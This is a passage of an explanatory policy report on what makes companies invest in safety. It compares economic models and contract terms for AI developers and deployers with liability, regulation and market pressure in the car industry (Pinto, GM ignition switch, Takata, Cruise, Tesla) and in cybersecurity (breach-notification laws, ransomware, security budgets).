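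Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters most. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the developer has already secured its share of the revenue, so it loses nothing by leaving safety work to the deployer as long as the product ends up almost as safe. In Tsoy's, the developer negotiates its fee after training, and doing less safety work would lower that fee.

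The deployers also behave differently. Without regulation, Laufer and colleagues' deployer adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, so any cut by the developer would make the final product less safe and reduce the revenue they share. Under the standard, the developer can cut without that loss because the deployer has to make up the difference. Tsoy's deployer already makes up the difference to reach its own target, so a standard below that target doesn't change what it does.

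A retailer that buys access to a finished model at the current price is closer to Tsoy's version, while a company that agrees to share revenue with a developer before the next model exists is closer to the other. A regulator who doesn't know which arrangement is more common has some reason to set standards for both companies somewhat above what each would do anyway.

### How contracts divide the risk

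The standard contracts of the large developers come close to Tsoy's assumption that deployers bear the cost of accidents. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of its Claude models, customers accept the model's answers "as is". They must decide whether the answers suit their purpose and whether a person should review them first, and they must warn their own users that factual statements may be false. Anthropic excludes liability for lost profits and goodwill, and it caps its other liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap also applies to negligence and strict liability, as far as the law allows.

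*AI Insurance Gap*, by the American law firm Honigman, gives the example of a business that pays $100,000 a year and so can recover at most that amount. If a flaw in the model cost the business $2 million, it would recover no more than 5% of its loss.

The cap protects the developer less when one flaw affects many customers. If every customer had a valid claim at least as large as its cap, the developer would owe a full year's revenue. Under these contracts, then, a developer can lose much more from a small fault that affects every customer than from one customer's disaster.

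Developers do offer some indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's losses. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that the model's answers infringe someone's intellectual property, for example if an author sues the retailer because its chatbot reproduced part of a book. The cap doesn't apply to this promise, although Honigman reports that most AI suppliers cap their indemnities. Anthropic's standard terms contain no similar promise covering claims by a shopper whom the chatbot misled about a refund. *Indemnifying AI Output*, by Fenwick, a law firm that advises startups, recommends that contracts treat intellectual-property claims separately from claims over biased or harmful answers.

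OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer a similar indemnity, which customers lose if they disabled or ignored relevant filtering or safety features. This gives deployers a financial reason to keep those features on, but only to protect themselves against copyright and similar claims. The same terms make users responsible for supervising AI agents and for what the agents do on their behalf, including purchases.

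Customers make promises to developers too. In a May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI requires customers to cover claims related to the applications they build with its models. If a shopper sued OpenAI over a retailer's chatbot, the retailer could end up paying.

An indemnity from the deployer can undo part of a law that makes developers liable. In Tsoy's model, the developer passes its liability on through a higher fee, and with an indemnity it may not need to raise the fee. But the indemnity is worth little if the deployer can't afford to pay. It is also unclear how well such contracts will work for AI agents. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic disclosed this uncertainty to investors.

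### Do business customers pay for safety?

Contracts that leave deployers with the losses may not remove the developer's reason to invest in safety. They could even strengthen customers' demand for it, since a retailer that has to pay for accidents should be willing to pay more for a model that causes fewer. The incentive works this way in Tsoy's model, but deployers there know how safe the developer's product is before they agree on a fee. A real retailer may have to rely on the developer's test results and a short trial of its own. If it can't tell which of two models is safer, it has no reason to pay more for either.

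A warranty can help with this problem because a promise about performance costs the supplier more to keep if the product is bad. Few AI suppliers seem to offer one. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* describes a study in which 17% of AI contracts warranted that the product would comply with its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for ordinary online software. Such a warranty covers safety only if the documentation makes claims about safety.

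Some large customers ask for more protection than the standard terms offer. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated buyers are pushing for performance warranties, rights to audit the supplier, and liability that depends on results. Suppliers are resisting some of these demands, but the law firm sees the balance slowly shifting toward buyers, at least where AI performs critical tasks. This evidence is the impression of lawyers who negotiate such deals, not a count of signed contracts. It also offers little insight into small businesses, which usually have to accept the standard terms.

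A survey of the car industry by the law firm Dykema suggests that many companies now regard AI liability as a matter for negotiation. The share of respondents who named the allocation of liability for AI driving decisions as a top legal concern fell from 78% to 48% in a year. Dykema attributes this to the industry accepting the issue as one to handle through contracts and insurance. However, respondents could choose only three concerns, and the latest survey added an option about data, so some of the fall may have come from respondents choosing that option instead. Only 17% chose the risks of contracting with AI suppliers, which surprised Dykema given how complicated those contracts are.

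It is harder to tell whether buyers pay extra for safety, because companies rarely publish the terms they negotiate. The most useful evidence would be prices, such as how much more a developer charges when it accepts a higher liability cap.

Customers can also put pressure on a developer by leaving. Anthropic's standard terms let a customer end the agreement at any time. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has committed to huge computing bills while its customers remain free to leave. If the retailer paying $100,000 a year leaves after an accident, the developer will lose more in fees in just over a year than the most it could have owed in capped damages, and much of its computing bill will stay the same.

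The threat of losing customers works best for harms that those customers feel themselves. A retailer may well change suppliers after its chatbot misleads shoppers, because those shoppers complain to the retailer. It has much less reason to switch if another company's agent, running on the same model, harms strangers.

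## What made carmakers spend on safety?

The people most at risk from a badly designed fuel tank are usually those who bought the car or ride in it. They can sue, complain to a regulator or buy from another carmaker next time. So the prospect of losing money should be more likely to make companies careful in the car industry than in most others.

Carmakers have felt pressure to spend on safety from lawsuits, regulators, buyers who prefer safer cars, and the occasional scandal or criminal trial. National regulation came late to the United States. In November 1965 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of resisting seat belts and other safety features. Congress passed two safety acts the next year, which led to the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It sets minimum safety standards for new cars and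 can order a recall when it finds a safety defect.

Buyers did not always want what the regulator required. Danley (2005), in *Polishing up the Pinto*, mentions something of a consumer revolt against seat-belt rules and proposed airbag requirements. But buyers do pay for some safety. The economist Kip Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, cites evidence that safer cars sell for higher prices. Buyers can only pay for safety they know about, and NHTSA did not begin publishing crash-test results for new models until the end of the 1970s, so people shopping for small cars in 1971 could not compare the safety of their fuel tanks.

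### A $15 repair

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968, aiming for a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The California Court of Appeal, in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), described the Pinto as a rush project in which styling decisions determined much of the engineering. The fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, with nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash and a row of exposed bolt heads in front of it. In Ford's tests, impacts at 21 miles per hour punctured the tank.

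The court priced the repairs. For $15.30 per car, less than 1% of the target price, Ford could have added a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle housing, a better bumper and eight more inches of crush space. The tank would then have survived a rear-end collision with a larger Ford at 34 to 38 miles per hour. (Ford was appealing against the verdict, so the court followed the usual practice of telling the facts in the light most favorable to the winning side.)

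In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind at somewhere between 28 and 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto burst into flames. Gray died of her burns. Her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned but survived. A jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and gave Gray's family about $560,000. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

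After that cut, the case cost Ford about $6.6 million in damages, enough to put the $15.30 package in 430,000 cars. Ford built almost 3.2 million Pintos, so equipping them all would have cost about $49 million. The jury's original $125 million award alone would have exceeded that. Ford faced roughly 117 lawsuits over rear-end crashes. A package that prevented all of them would have paid for itself if they cost Ford an average of $415,000 each. Ford settled related cases out of court, so it's hard to know whether skipping the package saved it money.

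### What the "$11 memo" was for

The calculation that made the Pinto famous was a different one. In 1977 Mother Jones (1977) published these figures from an internal Ford memo about fuel leaks and fires:

| Item | Number | Value or cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
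| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cars and light trucks modified** | **12.5 million** | **$11** | **$137.5 million** |

Ford's staff wrote the memo in 1973, when the Pinto had been on sale for almost three years, to argue against a regulation that NHTSA was considering. It dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end crashes. The 12.5 million vehicles were those of every manufacturer, and the benefits were savings to society as a whole, not savings on Ford's legal costs. Many people took the memo as proof that Ford had compared the cost of fixing the Pinto with the cost of paying its victims and had chosen the latter, but in 1991 the law professor Gary Schwartz showed that this reading was wrong in nearly every respect.

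The memo still put far too low a price on a life. NHTSA had worked out similar values in 1972, and Viscusi traces Ford's $200,000 to typical court awards for a death, which mostly replace the victim's lost income. Economists prefer to use what people will accept or pay for a small change in risk. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $910 a year for a job with a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they accept $9.1 million for one expected death. This sum, called the value of a statistical life, is the figure the US Department of Transportation was using when Viscusi wrote. It equals roughly $1.7 million in 1973 prices, and any value above about $690,000 would have reversed the memo's conclusion.

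Other Ford documents are better evidence that the company delayed safety improvements because of cost. The California Court of Appeal described a report that managers discussed in April 1971 on how much Ford would save by delaying even minimal fuel-system repairs. In a later case over a burned Mustang II, a Georgia court quoted a Ford memo that recommended deferring safety measures until 1976 to save $20.9 million. Managers who consider only the savings from delay may be ignoring lawsuits altogether, in which case the threat of paying damages cannot make them more careful.

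Schwartz also doubted that the Pinto was unusually deadly. According to figures Danley takes from Schwartz's article, Pintos had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars each year, compared with 7.3 for small cars and 6.8 for all vehicles. The Pinto's overall death rate was below the subcompact average in 1975 and 1976. But a Ford analysis covering 1975 to 1980 put its rate of deaths in rear-end crashes with fire, the kind of crash that burned Grimshaw, about 22% above that of comparable cars. Schwartz warned against reading much into the difference.

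### Recall and trial

Regulation covered the Pinto's fuel tank before the Grimshaw verdict in February 1978. A federal standard required 1977 models to withstand rear-end impacts without leaking much fuel. NHTSA estimated in 1983 that its fuel-system standard had cut the rate of fire deaths by 27%, though Danley points out that the number of such deaths was already fairly small.

Older Pintos were still on the road. In 1974, NHTSA had turned down a request to investigate them, but it opened an investigation the day after Nader and the writer of the magazine's Pinto article held a press conference in August 1977. In June 1978, with a formal recall order days away, Ford recalled 1.5 million cars. It denied that they were defective and said it wanted to end public concern.

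Carmakers and their suppliers often give in at this stage because a public hearing could hurt them more than the recall. In 2001 the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone first said it would fight NHTSA over tyres fitted to Ford Explorers. The tyre scandal had already halved its parent company's market value, and according to Danley, it soon changed its mind because it expected hearings to do more damage to its reputation. NHTSA had held fewer than ten such hearings since 1966.

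Ford also faced a criminal trial when Indiana charged it with reckless homicide after three teenage girls died in a burning Pinto in August 1978. *Is Pinto Criminal?* (Epstein, 1980) recounts how Ford got the trial moved about fifty miles because of local prejudice. The court could have fined Ford at most $30,000, but the company spent about $1 million on its defense and won an acquittal in 1980. The fine alone can't explain that spending. Ford was presumably worried about its reputation and the lawsuits that would follow a conviction.

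### General Motors and the 90-cent switch

General Motors (GM) had a simpler defect and ignored it for longer. The ignition switch in some GM small cars could slip out of the "run" position, which cut the engine's power and could keep the airbags from inflating. According to Viscusi, a GM engineering manager estimated in 2005 that changing the switch would cost 90 cents per car plus $400,000 for machinery. At that price, changing the switch in all 2.2 million cars that GM eventually recalled for the defect would have cost about $2.4 million.

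By 2007 many of the cars were on the road, and GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. It did not start one until February 2014. The law required GM to tell NHTSA within five days of finding a safety defect, but the maximum fine for not doing so was $35 million. If GM had considered only the fine, hiding the defect would have been $65 million cheaper than fixing it, even if GM was certain to be caught.

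The recall was worth its cost when deaths are counted, since even the 13 that GM at first attributed to the switch outweigh that cost at $9.1 million each. The administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims by January 2015 and eventually accepted 124, which come to $1.1 billion at the same value. Viscusi would have set the fine at $9.1 million per expected death, and higher if the company had a chance of concealing the problem.

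The delay was expensive for GM too. Its 2014 recalls, for this and other defects, covered at least 29 million vehicles and cost $4.1 billion. In 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case. The defect came to light through a lawsuit, not through NHTSA. The family of a woman who had died in a Chevrolet Cobalt sued GM, and an engineer they hired discovered that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number.

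### The risk analyses that juries punished

Viscusi found no sign that anyone at GM weighed $100 million against the likely lawsuits. The 315-page report that GM commissioned on the affair mentions no study of the switch's safety. Staff had classed the problem as one of customer "convenience". GM told employees in a memo to avoid terms such as "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "deathtrap" and "you're toast" in their reports. Employees had a name, the "GM nod", for agreeing in a meeting to a plan that nobody meant to carry out.

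Viscusi suspects that the courts helped create this culture. In a 1973 memo, a GM engineer named Edward Ivey estimated that preventing all deaths from fuel-fed fires would be worth $2.20 per new car, again at $200,000 a life. Lawyers for a burned family later used the memo against GM. They said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car, which would have been justified if GM had valued a life at about $780,000. In 1999 the jury awarded the family $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror complained that people were just numbers to GM. A judge later reduced the punitive damages to around $1 billion.

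Jurors see an injured child and a cheap part that might have prevented the injury, but not the millions of cars that would have carried the part without needing it. A company that studies a risk and then decides against the safest design leaves evidence that it knew about the danger. Viscusi cites experiments with mock jurors suggesting that even a proper analysis would not protect the company. So a company may decide that it is legally safer not to study the risk at all.

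This is a serious problem for the idea that liability makes companies careful, which assumes they estimate their expected losses. Viscusi wants companies to value lives at the full $9.1 million and wants the law to give their risk analyses some protection in return. He admits nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused GM's silence. His remedy also has a drawback, since victims often rely on these documents to prove their case. It would be difficult to write a rule that rewards honest analysis without hiding a report like Ford's from 1971.

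### Takata

GM could afford its recalls, but the Japanese airbag maker Takata could not. Heat and humidity could degrade the propellant in Takata's airbag inflators, causing them to explode and throw metal fragments at drivers and passengers. Takata had given carmakers false test data. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States and agreed to pay $1 billion, made up of a $25 million fine, $125 million for injured people and $850 million for carmakers.

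Takata filed for bankruptcy that June. American recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators, so the $850 million for carmakers came to less than $13 per inflator, and they had to pay much of the remaining cost themselves. By the end, a larger penalty could not have made Takata more careful, because it had no money left to pay it. The carmakers still had money to lose, which gave them a reason to check their next supplier's test data.

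### Cars that drive themselves

Carmakers face the same courts and regulators when they use AI in driver-assistance systems and driverless taxis. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The taxi hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide.

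Cruise paid small fines over its reports of the crash, $1.5 million to NHTSA and later a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing permission to operate did far more damage. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. It blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash wasn't the only cause, but a company can't catch up with its competitors if it can't run its cars.

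Tesla's biggest loss so far came in August 2025, when a jury ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, over a crash in Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury found Autopilot defective and put 33% of the blame on Tesla, according to Jones Day's *Who's Liable When AI Takes The Wheel?* (2025).

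Tesla could have paid much less by settling for $60 million, but Fortune (2025) reports that it refused. If Tesla had known how large the award would be, refusing would have made sense only if it thought its chance of losing was below about 25%, ignoring legal fees and the effect on other cases. It had some reason to be confident, because Jones Day notes that juries in other Autopilot cases had sided with Tesla and mainly blamed the driver.

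A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and the case went to a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw the verdict out, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The attorneys general argue that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems had stalled in March, and one of Tesla's lobbying firms has recently taken up the issue. A company can also reduce its exposure by getting the law changed, but that does not protect people at the roadside.

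Since the verdict, Tesla has settled at least one similar claim, over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD*). A group of Tesla customers also sued over claims that the cars could drive themselves, but an appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class because they had not shown that every buyer saw the same statement on Tesla's website (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). They have asked the full court to reconsider. If they fail, each buyer can still sue alone, but has much less reason to do so than a family that has lost someone in a crash.

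### Which pressures worked, and which of them AI has

Government rules and recalls probably did the most to change the cars in these cases. The fuel-tank standard applied to every manufacturer at once, so no company lost sales to a cheaper rival by complying, and it didn't depend on a victim winning in court. John Graham's study of American road deaths supports this view, since it found essentially no effect from liability. But the executives whom George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed ranked liability above regulation as an influence on design. They worked in many industries, and they may have been describing their worries more than the changes they made.

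Lawsuits seem to have been most useful for uncovering facts. The Grimshaw case brought out Ford's crash tests, and another lawsuit exposed GM's defective ignition switch. Regulators' fines did little by themselves. The effect of consumer demand is the hardest to judge from these cases, because buyers didn't know about the defects. Scandal had a powerful effect, but it centered on the Pinto and largely spared small cars with higher overall death rates, such as the Volkswagen Beetle.

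Most of this system now applies to AI in cars. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and the victims and the vehicle are usually easy to identify. But Jones Day points out that federal standards often assume a human driver, and in August 2025 NHTSA gave Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, the first exemption under a program for automated vehicles. Michigan, Florida and Nevada limit a manufacturer's liability when another company modifies its vehicle. AI developers might hope for the same treatment when other companies adapt their models.

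Schwartz could compare the Pinto with its rivals because governments count road deaths and registered cars. Nobody publishes a comparable rate of harm per million conversations for each chatbot, so a buyer can't easily tell a dangerous chatbot from one that has only had bad press. People are also less likely to notice that a chatbot has harmed them than that their car has caught fire.

The United States also has no agency that can order a defective AI model off the market the way NHTSA can order a recall. But AI models should often be easier to repair than cars. GM had to get millions of cars into workshops, whereas Cruise could recall its 950 cars by updating their software, and a developer can often change a model on its own servers without the customer doing anything. Cheap repairs give a company less reason to hide a defect, but also less reason to find it before launch. Carmakers test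 a switch before they install it partly to avoid costs like the $4.1 billion that GM spent on recalls.

AI companies may already share one of the carmakers' problems. They test their models before release and record the failures they find, much as Ford recorded its crash tests. If courts treat those records mainly as proof that a company knew about a danger, its lawyers may advise it to test less or write less down. Courts could discourage this by also treating a failure to test as negligence, so that a company with no records would fare no better before a jury than one with bad results.

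## What made companies spend on cybersecurity?

A company could lose its customers' data and hear nothing more about it, because victims of identity theft might never learn which company had lost their details. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) reports that identity theft cost American companies and consumers about $56 billion in 2005, and that data breaches at companies caused up to 35% of known cases. In one survey the paper cites, 56% of victims did not know how the thief had got their details.

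### Why poor security was cheap

The average identity theft in 2005 took $6,383, but the person whose identity was stolen lost only $422. Banks, card issuers and shops absorbed most of the rest. The bank that refunds a fraudulent purchase is rarely the company that lost the card number, and it can't fix that company's computers. This weakens the argument of critics of regulation who took these figures to mean that business already bore the cost of bad security.

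Companies that lost data usually paid little for it. In 2016 Sasha Romanosky analysed more than 12,000 cyber incidents and found that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. Retailers lost about three times that share to shoplifting and other missing stock. A few incidents cost far more, so the average was in the millions. But a shop with $50 million in revenue and a 10% chance each year of a typical incident would expect to lose about $20,000 a year from such incidents, which would not pay for one security engineer.

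Buyers also had trouble rewarding companies with better security because they couldn't tell which companies those were. If a payroll service spends an extra $20 per customer on security, it can't charge more for it and may lose business to a cheaper rival. Economists call this a lemons problem, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows. Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, applies it to companies looking for business partners that protect data well. A retailer choosing between two AI models has the same problem because it can't tell which is safer.

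Software sellers also used their contracts to limit their liability. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability below $10 million. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case proceed.

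People who have no contract with the seller face different obstacles when they sue. Hyperdimensional points out that most liability law deals with physical harm, and that courts have struggled to say what reasonable care means for a software developer. The essay still argues for keeping traditional software's protection from liability, because it credits software with much of America's recent growth and warns that lawsuits would end that growth.

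### Breach-notification laws

In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell people when their data had leaked, and by 2018 every state had a similar law. A company that suffers a breach now has to pay for call centres, notification letters and often credit monitoring, and it risks losing customers who read the letters. Lawmakers hoped the laws would persuade companies to prevent breaches and prompt affected people to protect themselves, for example by cancelling a card.

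Romanosky and colleagues tested the laws using identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for each state and half-year from 2002 to 2009. They could not rely on breach counts, because the laws themselves made companies report more breaches. States passed their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in a state after its law with the change over the same months in states that had no law yet. They also adjusted for incomes, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

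State data breach notification laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. If breaches cause 350 of every 1,000 identity thefts, the laws would prevent about 21 of them. An early version of the study, with data up to 2007, found only a 2% reduction, according to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. Some of the benefit presumably came from people cancelling their cards, so the effect on companies' security must have been smaller.

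The effect of a data-breach notification law seems to depend on its details. Kesari (2024) compared each state that passed such a law to a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it. According to the abstract, which Public Citizen reproduces, laws that required companies to notify a state regulator cut identity-theft reports by about 10%. A basic duty to tell customers and a right for customers to sue each had a small effect. Laws that also covered low-risk breaches raised reports by 4%, perhaps because people who receive too many notices stop reading them.

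*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* covers the laws that states passed from 2003 to 2018 and finds no decrease in the number or size of breaches. But if a law prevents 20 breaches and reveals 20 that would have stayed hidden, the count stays the same. Romanosky and colleagues avoided this problem.

Notification laws work partly through fear of losing customers, and that fear may be exaggerated. In September 2014, customers of the home-improvement chain Home Depot learned that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers from it. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared debit-card sales over 20 weeks at 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main competitor, and 114 stores that were farther away. It found no larger drop in sales at the stores near a Lowe's, where angry customers could have switched more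 easily.

The estimate for sales is imprecise and doesn't rule out a fall of about 16% at the stores near a Lowe's. The estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss customers who cut back equally at both groups of stores. Hydari and colleagues cite another study, in which a retailer's customers spent less through the sales channel that criminals had breached. Many of them moved to the retailer's other channels, and the effect faded.

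### What investors noticed

A fall in the share price can hurt a company's managers even if its customers stay. Early studies found that breaches had small effects. One study that Romanosky and colleagues describe found that share prices fell 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, but the loss did not last. In another study, breached companies' sales rose over the following year compared with those of similar companies.

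Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues published a more detailed study in 2021, covering attacks on American public companies from 2005 to 2017. Share prices fell by about 1% when attackers took customers' financial information, and hardly moved after other attacks. For a company worth $10 billion, 1% is $100 million, or 500 times the cost of the typical incident in Romanosky's data. Sales growth also slowed at large companies and retailers. Boards responded by cutting chief executives' bonuses and strengthening risk management. This is some of the best evidence that an attack changes a company's risk appetite, but it is weaker evidence of how companies behave when they have not been attacked.

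Investors can react only to breaches they hear about. Yahoo disclosed two enormous breaches in 2016, after it had agreed to sell its main business to Verizon, and Verizon then cut the price by $350 million. Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required public companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Companies must also describe each year how they manage cyber risk.

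### Banks, business customers and regulators

Unlike individual victims, the banks and card companies that paid for fraud had a contract they could enforce. In 2004 the major card companies agreed on a common security standard for every business that handles card numbers. If a shop ignores the standard, its bank can pass on penalties, and in the worst case the shop can lose the right to accept cards, which for most shops would be a much bigger loss than any lawsuit.

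By early 2017, Home Depot had reportedly agreed to pay at least $179 million over its data breach. Only about $19.5 million of that was for customers, and most of the rest went to card companies and banks. Even so, the total was about 0.2% of one year's revenue. Complying with the card industry's security standard also doesn't guarantee good security. An assessor certified the retailer Target as compliant in 2013, a couple of months before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers from it.

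Business customers apply similar pressure by sending suppliers security questionnaires. A bank might ask a payroll service whether it encrypts data, how quickly it fixes known flaws and when an outsider last tested its systems. Many customers also want an independent auditor's report, which helps with the lemons problem because they don't have to rely on the supplier's own claims. A supplier that would lose a $2 million contract without the report has reason to pay $100,000 for it, even if it thinks a breach is unlikely.

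Regulators can order a company to improve its security after a breach. The FTC's orders often require a security programme and regular outside assessments for 20 years. These orders have to be specific, and in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out one that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have reasonable security without explaining what that meant. Regulators can also set requirements without waiting for a breach. Since 2017, New York's financial regulator has made banks and insurers appoint a security chief, test their systems and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

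Equifax faced several of these pressures at once after its 2017 breach. The company keeps credit records on most American adults, who generally aren't its customers and can't take their records elsewhere. Attackers stole data on about 147 million people through a software flaw that could have been fixed about two months earlier. Equifax's share price fell by roughly a third within days, but lenders kept buying its reports, and its revenue rose slightly the next year.

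In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and potentially $700 million, to settle with the FTC, another federal agency and most of the states. The lower figure is about $3.90 per victim. A related class-action settlement required it to spend at least $1 billion over five years on data security and related technology. That is about $200 million a year, or 6% of its revenue at the time. Unlike a fine, the court order forced Equifax to spend the money on precautions.

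### Ransomware

Ransomware makes companies bear a larger share of the harm from an attack, which gives them more reason to spend on security. A thief who copies a hospital's records mainly harms the patients, but a ransomware gang locks the records and demands payment to unlock them, so the hospital itself can't work. The gang can demand payment even if the records are worth nothing to anyone else. In the earlier example budget for a $10 million breach, a company that bore all of the harm spent almost three times as much on security as one that bore a fifth.

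A single breach can cost a company billions of dollars. In February 2024 attackers got into Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the United States, through a system that had a password but no second identity check. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and put its total costs from the attack that year at around $3 billion, far more than adding the second check would have cost.

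Companies still don't bear all the harm from attacks. While Change Healthcare's systems were down, hospitals and pharmacies across the country struggled to get paid. Many ransomware gangs now also steal data and threaten to publish it, which could harm the people whose data it is. Vaaler suggests that companies may insure against attacks instead of preventing them, or leave the problem to the police, with Colonial Pipeline as a possible example. Colonial shut down a major fuel pipeline in 2021 and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, around half of which the FBI later recovered.

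No study described here isolates the effect of ransomware on security budgets. Budgets grew by 16% in 2021 and 17% in 2022, according to IANS and Artico Search's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), a survey by an advisory firm and a recruiter. Ransomware was in the news throughout both years, so it may have contributed. But IANS and Artico Search attribute the growth to the recovery from the pandemic, and security spending barely changed as a share of revenue.

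### What companies spend now

The same survey, of 587 security chiefs, found that security took 10.9% of the average company's IT budget and 0.69% of its revenue in 2025. Almost nine in ten respondents were in the United States, and 42% worked in finance or technology. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* describes another survey, of more than 200 security chiefs in retail and hospitality. In those industries, security took 5.8% of IT budgets and 0.75% of revenue in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*.

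The research firm Gartner (2025) forecast that buyers worldwide would spend $240 billion on information security in 2026. Gartner has since raised that forecast to $247.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner's 12.7% forecast*. In July, Gartner (2026) forecast that total IT spending for the year would be $6.37 trillion, up from its February forecast of $6.15 trillion. Security would therefore make up about 3.9% of IT spending in 2026.

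| Source | What it covers | Share of IT spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search | 587 security chiefs, mostly American, 2025 | 10.9% | 0.69% |
| Help Net Security | Retail and hospitality, 2025 | 5.8% | 0.75% |
| Gartner and Software Strategies Blog | Worldwide market, 2026 forecast | 3.9% | – |

Gartner's share is lower partly because it covers purchases but not the pay of in-house security staff, which makes up 39% of the average security budget in the IANS survey. Gartner's IT total also includes phones, telecoms and $822 billion for data-centre equipment, much of it for AI. A company that compares its own share with Gartner's 4% could conclude that it spends generously when its competitors spend twice as much.

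Some of the survey figures are hard to reconcile. The retail and hospitality companies spent an average of 3.9% of revenue on IT. Security spending of 0.75% of revenue would be about 19% of that, but the reported share was 5.8%. Different companies may have answered each question, or a few high figures may have pulled up an average. In the IANS survey, security spending rose from 0.48% of revenue in 2022 to 0.63% in 2023, although security budgets grew by only 6%. If the same companies had answered both times, their revenue would have had to fall by about 19%. A change in who responded is more likely, so the survey's estimate of the share of revenue spent on security is more reliable than the increase it shows.

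Security spending also varies with company size. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that security budgets in the 2026 IANS survey were about $1 million at companies with revenue of up to $100 million, and more than $30 million at those above $10 billion. That is at least 1% of revenue for the smaller companies, but around 0.3% for a company just over $10 billion. Large companies can spread the cost of a security team over more business, so their lower percentage doesn't prove that they care less about security.

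Cybersecurity budgets are now growing slowly. The average budget rose by 5% in 2026, but *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the median budget in the same survey did not grow at all. But BCG, a consultancy, found that over 80% of about 300 security leaders were still increasing their budgets. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of companies.

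The 2026 IANS survey also found that ownership and financial performance mattered most for budget growth. Budgets rose at 71% of venture-backed companies and 52% of publicly listed ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that exposure sets the budget, because a company whose profits fall has the same data to protect from the same attackers but less money to protect it.

### Has the spending reduced losses?

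Americans reported to the FBI that they lost $4.2 billion to internet crime in 2020 and $16.6 billion in 2024, while security's share of IT budgets in the IANS survey rose from 8.6% to 11.9%. The comparison is rough, since most of the FBI's total comes from scams against people and businesses that a better firewall would not have stopped. Losses might also have been much higher without the security spending.

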